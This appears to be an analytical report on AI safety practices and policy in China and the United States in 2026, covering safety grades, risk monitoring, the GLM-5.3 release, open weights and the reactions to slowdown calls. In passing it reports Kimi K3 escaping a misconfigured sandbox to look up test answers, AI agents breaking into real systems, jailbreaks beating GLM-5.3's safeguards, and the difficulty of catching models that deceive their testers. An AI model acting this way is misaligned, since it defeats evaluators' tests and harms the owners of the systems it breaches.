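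Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". According to Colville, the company did not mention the model's tendency to leave the sandbox. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the model got out of a misconfigured sandbox and looked up the answers online when Frontier Security tested it in August using benchmark software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

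These disclosures add to the evidence against Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks.

None of the papers that Colville read describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking another organisation's systems. This may not have happened, or the companies may not have disclosed it. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American companies have no comprehensive federal duty to disclose incidents either, and the public first heard of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from Hugging Face. But OpenAI and Anthropic later published accounts of their incidents, and it is not yet clear whether a Chinese company would do the same.

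Less evidence is available about the other two large companies, Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent Cloud wrote guidance on agent safety with CAICT, but it advises others and does not test Tencent's own models. ByteDance has a new safety department, but its size is unclear, and in a Chinese internet company it could spend most of its time on forbidden content. If the department's head could delay a release, that would matter a great deal.

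AI developers' safety staffing is hard to compare, in China or elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with safety work in both its Qwen team and its security team, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Outsiders would learn more from the number of people who test for dangerous abilities, and the number of chips they may use, than from either description.

### Independent ratings

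The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, to grade nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them into a score, where 4.0 is an A. The table shows the results overall and in four of the areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
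|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
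| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" is the column most relevant to expertise. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps a person do harm, and access for outside testers before release. All three Chinese companies failed it. Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI on "Current harms", which includes scores on standard safety benchmarks and protection against tampering. Their models behave tolerably on ordinary safety tests, but the companies show little sign of looking for catastrophic abilities.

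A company's nationality alone doesn't predict its grade well. Anthropic leads xAI by more than it leads Z.ai, and the company with the lowest grade is French. Still, the top four are all American-owned, and no Chinese company came close to the top three.

The grades measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey, which only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered. A company that tests thoroughly but doesn't disclose it would look much like one that doesn't test. The reviewers did receive a guide to Chinese regulation so they wouldn't mark companies down just for working under a different system. Some of the marking also depends on policy views. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute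 left out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, so the ratings cover only half of China's six best-known developers.

American frameworks are also weaker than their length suggests. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. But outsiders could criticise these retreats only because the earlier promises were public. DeepSeek has not published any thresholds, so outsiders could not tell if it abandoned one.

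No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The reviewers described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". This finding is especially awkward for Z.ai because, according to Colville, Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company's goal is artificial superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

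### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models rather than company policies. It began with results for the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Developers assess their own models using different methods and nobody checks the results, while most outside tests happen only once. The platform is meant to solve both problems by evaluating all the developers' models independently and repeatedly.

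An index of this kind has to combine what a model can do with how well its safeguards work. A simplified example, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows how the two can pull in opposite directions:

risk = capability × share of harmful requests that get through.

Suppose one model has a capability score of 20 and lets through half of harmful requests. Its risk score is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Its successor has a capability score of 80 and lets through 30%, so its risk score is 80 × 0.3 = 24, more than double the first model's even though its safeguards are better.

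In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse unsurprisingly improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. A developer can train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent and easily check that it does, and Chinese developers have years of practice in making chatbots refuse requests. Training a model not to deceive its testers is much harder, since a model that has learned to deceive them may pass the check. This difference in difficulty may connect Concordia AI's two reports from that year.

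In July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform and reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. This does not mean that a catastrophe has become several times as likely. If an index gives extra weight to crossing a threshold, a small gain in ability can produce a large jump. Comparing indices across versions of the platform is also sound only if Concordia AI rescored the older models by the new method.

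Government tests support the part of the story about rising capability, at least for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models that came out four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

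On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

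Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, describes a model card (the document that accompanies a release) in which Z.ai admits that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew faster than the company expected. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.3 still trailed both American models at exploiting flaws.

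The company described three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. The first two normally run on the developer's servers, so they apply to people who use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai. Only the training is built into the weights, and the Peking University experiments on rebound suggest how easily further training could undo it. Two weeks of work on the server protections would therefore have done little to make the open version safer.

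A competitor's test suggests that the open version was poorly protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. All five authors wrote for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting some open releases, according to Business Standard. The test needs repeating by someone with no stake in the result, which is feasible because anyone can download the model. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published on 17 September. That finding supports their claims about the model's capabilities more than their claims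 about its safeguards. In July, CAISI had judged the previous model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

American developers have restricted access for longer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their strongest models for this work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks' access and then published the weights. Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but hardly long enough for the owners of vulnerable software to repair it. Z.ai claimed to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects with GLM-5.3, according to IlSoftware.it's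 *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026).

Z.ai kept a little control through the licence, which requires some large companies that offer the model as a service to undergo a security review by Z.ai. This may influence a cloud provider with a reputation to protect, but it won't stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server.

Z.ai also published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which the company said included only those already known. The ledger later disappeared, and the company now says on its website that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure by Chinese companies depends on the government even when the companies are willing.

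Moonshot later curbed the use of Kimi for cyber offence, Concordia AI reported at the end of October. Such curbs can make Moonshot's own service safer and could shape its next model, but they can't restrict the copies of Kimi K3 that people downloaded over the summer.

### Compliance and the shortage of chips

After talking to people at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Graylin and colleagues report that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though it was getting more attention in some safety institutions.

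Sheehan gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Chinese companies must run a battery of tests and submit the results before a release. This takes many hours of staff time, and he says the overwhelming majority of it goes to political and social content. Graylin, Sheehan and the reviewers of the AI Safety Index reached much the same view from different evidence, so that view is probably right about the typical laboratory in mid-2026. Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's disclosures are exceptions, since no public rule seems to have required either.

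Compliance still has some value. In 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out their first rules for generative AI, a longer delay than Z.ai's. Sheehan thinks the same regulatory system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country's could, if the Party came to see them as being as serious a threat as forbidden content. But a company focused on compliance looks only for the dangers listed in the rules, so it is likely to miss one that regulators haven't thought of.

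Several of the people Graylin met replied that American limits on chips make Chinese AI less safe. They argued that a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners, so the United States would allow more chips if it cared about safety. The shortage is real. Practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and adapting models to them also takes up engineers' time. Some tests do need a lot of computing power, such as those in which many agents each work for hours.

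But the chip shortage explains only part of what is missing. A company needs no chips to publish a framework, protect whistleblowers or say who can stop a release. Fangcun AI tested a DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's help. xAI and Mistral received failing grades even though they face no comparable American limits. And a laboratory that obtained another thousand chips would be under strong pressure to use them to train its next model. The people who blame the shortage also have an interest in doing so, since the request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American restriction lists.

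The claim will be easier to judge soon. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects Chinese developers to have considerably more computing power, at home and abroad, by the end of 2026. If a lack of chips was the obstacle, developers should publish more safety testing as their supply grows.

Triolo was more hopeful than Graylin about the wider field and found that Chinese thinking on safety had advanced considerably in a year. His best example was Shanghai AI Lab, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Yet he saw little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, so even capable testers in China may not see a model until its public release.

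### The argument over open weights

The Chinese case for open weights starts with cyber defence. Developers argue that security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and run it on their own machines, The Straits Times reports. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, an American closed model refused requests for help with the defence, and GLM-5.2 did the work instead, according to Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors. A safeguard that can't tell victims from attackers harms the victims by refusing them help.

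Supporters also make a political case. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from the Tsinghua security centre CISS, examines how far open models are global public goods, and Loke describes openness as Beijing's answer to the fear of an "AI Iron Curtain". Openness also has a national advantage, since people who build on Chinese technology may view China more favourably, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out. These arguments have no bearing on whether a particular model is safe to release, but they explain why officials would be slow to forbid its release.

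Money matters at least as much in deciding whether to release a model openly. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Text chatbots earn little in China, so developers' growth increasingly comes from abroad, where open models have helped them win users.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it, as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin accepted in the London declaration. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured, anyone with enough hardware may be able to do by the autumn whatever a closed American model can do to a computer network this spring. Hardware is still an obstacle, though not for a criminal group with money. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, which rules out an ordinary laptop.

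Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders benefit first from open weights. They help defenders who can act quickly, such as a large bank with its own security team. But a hospital running old software may take a year to install a patch, and in the meantime attackers have the same model. This is a stronger argument for longer delays before releasing models with strong cyber abilities than for a permanent ban. It doesn't cover biological weapons, because defenders have no patch to install against them.

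A second disagreement is about whether one company's restraint achieves anything. If Moonshot will publish a similar model next month, Z.ai does little for safety by delaying its own release and may lose customers. That is a reason for a rule that applies to all developers, and Chinese regulators are better placed than any company to impose one.

So far, Chinese officials have allowed developers to release their strongest models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and warned about AI's risks in the same speech. He used the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放), which *AI Under Heaven—01* traces to a 2017 policy document and interprets as a broad term for sharing research and technology. Officials could therefore restrict the most powerful models without contradicting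 the slogan.

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code and restrictions on those that find vulnerabilities. Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. But GLM-5.3 is very good at finding vulnerabilities, and anyone abroad can download it, so the ministries will have to decide whether publishing its successor's weights counts as an export.

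## How the slowdown calls of 2026 were received in China and the United States

Two calls for slower development of frontier AI reached China and the United States in 2026. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was dated 28 July, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September. Chinese state media, both governments and rival companies replied to the essay within days, so readers can compare how people in different positions reacted to the same warning.

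### What Amodei proposed

In a post reproduced in Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), Amodei said his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained why the AI industry should slow down and proposed a three-part plan. Anthropic would start the first part alone by giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The news agency ANI listed the other two parts as coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

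The essay also proposed measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a Reuters report that Amodei would limit any slowdown by democracies so that American companies kept their lead over China.

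The slowdown and the restrictions fit together. Suppose that American laboratories are eight months ahead, that Chinese laboratories don't slow down, and that the Americans want to stay at least two months ahead. They can then afford a total delay of

8 − 2 = 6 months.

One argument for export controls is that if they extend the American lead over China to 12 months, American developers can slow down by ten months to work on safety. This makes American caution depend on China staying behind, and a Chinese reader could fully accept the danger of AI and still resent that. Amodei saw part of the problem. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

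### Chinese state media

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September and said its true purpose was to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. The next day, China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The same day, CNA reports, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

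The newspapers were right that Amodei sought to restrict Chinese AI, since he asked for that openly in his essay. Their account of his motives is weaker. Endorsements from two rivals are poor evidence of a coordinated plan, and offering outsiders permanent access would be odd if his only aim were to please investors. The charge of exclusion is only partly fair, because global cooperation was one of the essay's three steps. Still, it is hard to see why China would cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind.

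Neither the Global Times nor China Daily denied that AI could escape control, and both used the danger as a reason to include China. The Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", and China Daily urged China and the United States to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

The Global Times then quoted experts who were much more dismissive. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. A third expert also worked on trade. The article quotes no AI researchers, though readers could easily assume that is what "experts" means in the headline. It is therefore evidence of the newspaper's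 position more than of scientific opinion.

### Chinese officials

On the day of the Global Times editorial, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His article is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies were inventing the danger to attract investors. Chen evidently thought the models' abilities were real, though a security minister has his own reasons to emphasise foreign threats.

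TC260's September 2026 framework shows that Chinese officials were also preparing for loss of control. They differed from Amodei mainly on the remedy. According to NDTV, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and include a role for outside researchers in auditing open models. Since early 2026, the government has also been pushing companies to use AI in every industry. Officials can sincerely want both controls on dangerous agents and the fastest possible spread of AI, because they expect standards and regulation to contain the risk.

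The foreign ministry's tone also depended on the proposal. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo, who had complained of fearmongering, said two weeks later that China was willing to continue talking with the United States about AI. He added that the United Nations should remain the main channel. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which suggests that the Chinese government does not consider the danger an American invention.

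### Chinese scholars

The most detailed Chinese commentary comes from scholars of international relations. Several wrote about AI risk in May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects their views, which predate the slowdown calls.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argued that talk of an "AI race" increases mistrust and weakens the incentive to work on safety. She considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She also worried that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In September, according to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown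 Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, Xiao linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models. She can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Amodei has something to gain from saying so, and a poll that asked only whether she supported his plan would not capture her belief about the danger.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control over autonomous systems among the subjects on which the two countries should cooperate. She warned, however, that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. State media raised almost the same objection four months later, which suggests that it was already common among Chinese scholars.

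The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, gave a stronger warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It cited Anthropic's Mythos as evidence of how quickly AI was advancing. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua's CISS, wanted China and the United States to assess the risk of losing control of AI agents.

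After the essay appeared, Xin Qiang of Fudan's Center for American Studies criticised the United States for taking AI risk too lightly. He told the Global Times that the country was so focused on containing China that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". In the same newspaper, Li Yong accused American companies of using AI risk as an excuse.

Other Chinese experts gave frontier risk a lower priority. Before the May summit, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese discussion was still mainly about existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some experts asked why the United States kept presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacked even a basic federal AI framework. That is a fair question about American policy, but it has no bearing on whether American scientists have judged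 the risk correctly.

Tsinghua CISS sees a consensus emerging in China that resembles Western concern about AI risk. Its examples are DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's Tang Jie, who have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation. Two executives are weak evidence of a consensus, particularly since outside reviewers rated both companies poorly on safety. Supporting safety evaluation is also very different from supporting a slowdown.

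None of these scholars endorsed Amodei's plan, but this is weak evidence that they opposed it, because state media were attacking the plan. Their comments also reveal little about what the people who build and test Chinese models thought. Huawei's Eric Xu offered one industry view that week, suggesting that Chinese companies might need to speed up before they could see the risks.

### American companies, researchers and politicians

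The American replies were at least as divided. Trump said on 13 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said two days later that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for their creations but also thought it important to stay ahead.

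Some of the strongest support for slowing down came from inside the leading companies. Two Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could cause human extinction in the near future. A September column in Jewish World Review reports that OpenAI's chief scientist advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on common safety standards. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also wanted Trump and Xi to use their September meeting to start gaining time to deal with the risks, including loss of control. These views may not represent American researchers as a whole, since researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were split almost evenly between wanting slower and faster progress.

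Amodei's proposals would have helped his own company in some ways and hurt it in others. Tom's Hardware reports that many users were switching from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would have hindered those competitors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Giving evaluators permanent access would have risked embarrassing disclosures around the time of the share sale. The offer of access is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the requests about China.

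Opponents of restrictions had interests too. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft warned against limits on open-weight models, according to CoinGape. Nvidia sells chips that run such models, so it gains when more people download the models. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because it suits Anthropic has the same reason to discount Nvidia's position.

### Chinese AI as the danger

Some American warnings present China as the main danger. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Anthropic had made a similar argument in May. According to Fudan University, the company released a report during the Beijing summit warning that Chinese laboratories could use foreign computing power, distillation and loopholes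 in export controls to get within a few months of American models.

Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he was referring to models used in cyberattacks. The Carnegie Endowment, by contrast, expected Chinese models to have capabilities and risks comparable to those of American ones soon, and pointed out that people can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe no matter where it was built.

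These arguments lead to different policies. If the danger is what the Chinese government would do with the most powerful AI, it makes sense to slow down China but perhaps not the United States. If the danger is weak safeguards, the answer is better safeguards, and it is legitimate to complain that testers easily broke GLM-5.3's. If any sufficiently powerful model is dangerous, an American lead gives only limited protection, because an American model could cause the disaster.

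Bessent's argument is weakest when applied to the incidents of 2026. American AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A larger American lead would not have prevented either. His warning also suited American companies and trade policy, much as Chen Yixin's warning about Mythos suited a Chinese government that wants to rely less on foreign technology. Each official described the other country's models as a threat and said much less about his own country's models.

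### The dialogue between the two governments

The May 2026 agreement to hold an AI dialogue ended a two-year break. The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western groups continued, with about a dozen since 2023.

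Some American specialists doubted that new talks would achieve much. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommended a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure through export controls. But that pressure could reinforce the Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, noted in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that a Chinese state media article had already accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

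On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). American officials called the November talks the first (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments may have been counting different things. But the setting matters, because China would naturally raise chips in trade talks.

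The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. China already has a reporting rule, while the United States has no comprehensive federal one and so has more to do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

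In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Amodei had asked for very similar restrictions in September. His essay may have had nothing to do with the decision, but a Chinese sceptic could point out that the government had adopted some of the plan's measures against China without adopting any of the slowdown it proposed.

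Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a Chinese statement that promised more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. At a summit of Pacific leaders the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

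On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict what he had said the day before, since a deal between two countries is not global regulation, but it differs sharply from his dismissal of the warnings in September. KJZZ's report mentions no separate session of technical experts in November. The known results were therefore a principle for military AI and a promise of guardrails, neither of which requires any company to slow down.

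### Does position in the race explain the reactions?

In Qi's article, Ma Jihua gave the simplest version of this explanation, that whoever is losing a lead wants the others to slow down. A company or country that is behind would be expected to oppose a slowdown and to find reasons to think the danger is small. The table compares these predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | What fits | What doesn't fit |
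|---|---|---|
| People in the leading country want a slowdown | Amodei and Altman called for one | Trump and Johnson rejected it |
| Calls for a slowdown grow as the lead shrinks | The calls came as Chinese models were catching up | They also came after American AI agents had broken into real systems |
| People in the country that is behind play down the danger | Li Yong called the warnings an excuse | Cai Cuihong wanted cooperation on loss of control, and Chen Yixin warned about American models |
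| Views stay the same while positions do | Bessent kept defending the American lead | Trump went from dismissing the warnings to promising joint guardrails |

The first row is the biggest problem for the explanation. Amodei treats the American lead as time the country can spend on safety, while Trump treats it as something the country would lose by slowing down. If a country's position explains both views equally well, it can't be used to predict which one someone will hold. It also can't explain why citizens of the same country disagree. Their employers' interests explain some of that disagreement, as with Nvidia, but not why an Anthropic researcher and a Chinese foreign policy think tank fear similar things.

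National position explains which remedies people accept much better than it explains how they judge the danger. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Cai wanted reciprocal arrangements that did not restrict open-source models, and China's negotiators in Geneva wanted chips. Each preferred a form of safety that would not weaken their own side. Amodei and the more worried Chinese scholars differed much less about the danger itself.

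Either fear of competition or fear of accidents could explain the timing of the slowdown calls. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index as showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared later that month. Anthropic had already spoken favourably of slowing down in June, which suggests that neither event created its view, but Chinese models were improving then too, so competition could still have been a motive.

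This episode also doesn't show how Chinese commentators would have received a slowdown by itself, because Amodei combined it with restrictions on China. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had accepted that dangerous models might need to wait before release, in a statement addressed to governments and developers generally. The chip controls may therefore have caused much of the hostility, although two scientists who regularly sign such statements can't be taken to represent other commentators.

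This was a single episode involving two countries, and the United States was ahead throughout, so the effect of being ahead can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. If a Chinese company took the lead, it would be more informative to see whether Amodei, the Global Times and the Chinese scholars still described the danger as they had in 2026. A change in Amodei's policy would prove little, because under his own rule he would no longer support an American slowdown.

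## When agreement among experts is evidence, and how multinational panels differ

Dario Amodei and the more worried Chinese scholars wanted different things done about AI, but they described the danger in similar terms. Whether that counts as two confirmations, one from each side of the race, depends on how they came to agree.

### Why independence matters

Suppose experts call an AI system dangerous 80% of the time when it is dangerous and 40% of the time when it isn't. If one expert calls a system dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous double. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) should move to 1 to 2 (33%). If a second expert examines the system separately and agrees, the odds double again, to 1 to 1 (50%). But if the second expert just repeats the first, the odds stay at 1 to 2, because she would have agreed even if the system were safe.

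*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, gives a test for whether another person's agreement with an expert adds evidence. It does only if that person is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. A guru's followers fail the test because they believe whatever he tells them, so even a thousand of them add no evidence. A colleague who reads the expert's paper, looks hard for a mistake and finds none does add evidence, even though she didn't discover the result herself.

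Most experts are somewhere between the follower and the independent discoverer, and they can make the same errors without being dishonest. Researchers who trained in the same few laboratories tend to pick up the same assumptions about what AI can do. People who work for one company see the same internal results and share an interest in its success. Funders influence which questions researchers study, so a whole field may consider a risk small because nobody paid for the research that would reveal it. Experts who changed their minds after the break-in at Hugging Face mostly relied on the same few accounts of it.

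Two astronomers who predict an eclipse for the same minute agree because both are right, so agreement alone is not a sign that experts' opinions are dependent. Agreement is a problem when the experts share the same error.

Dates can sometimes help show whether one forecast could have influenced another. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua predicted that artificial general intelligence would take another 15 to 20 years, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. That range, 2040 to 2045, includes 2042, the year by which researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving. Neither forecast could have influenced the other, because the researchers answered the survey a year before the lecture and AI Impacts published the results nine months after it. But Zhang may have known the previous survey's date of 2047, and he and the researchers had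 seen many of the same models and test scores. Their agreement is therefore some evidence, but weaker than if they had reached their estimates independently.

### A formula for correlated opinions

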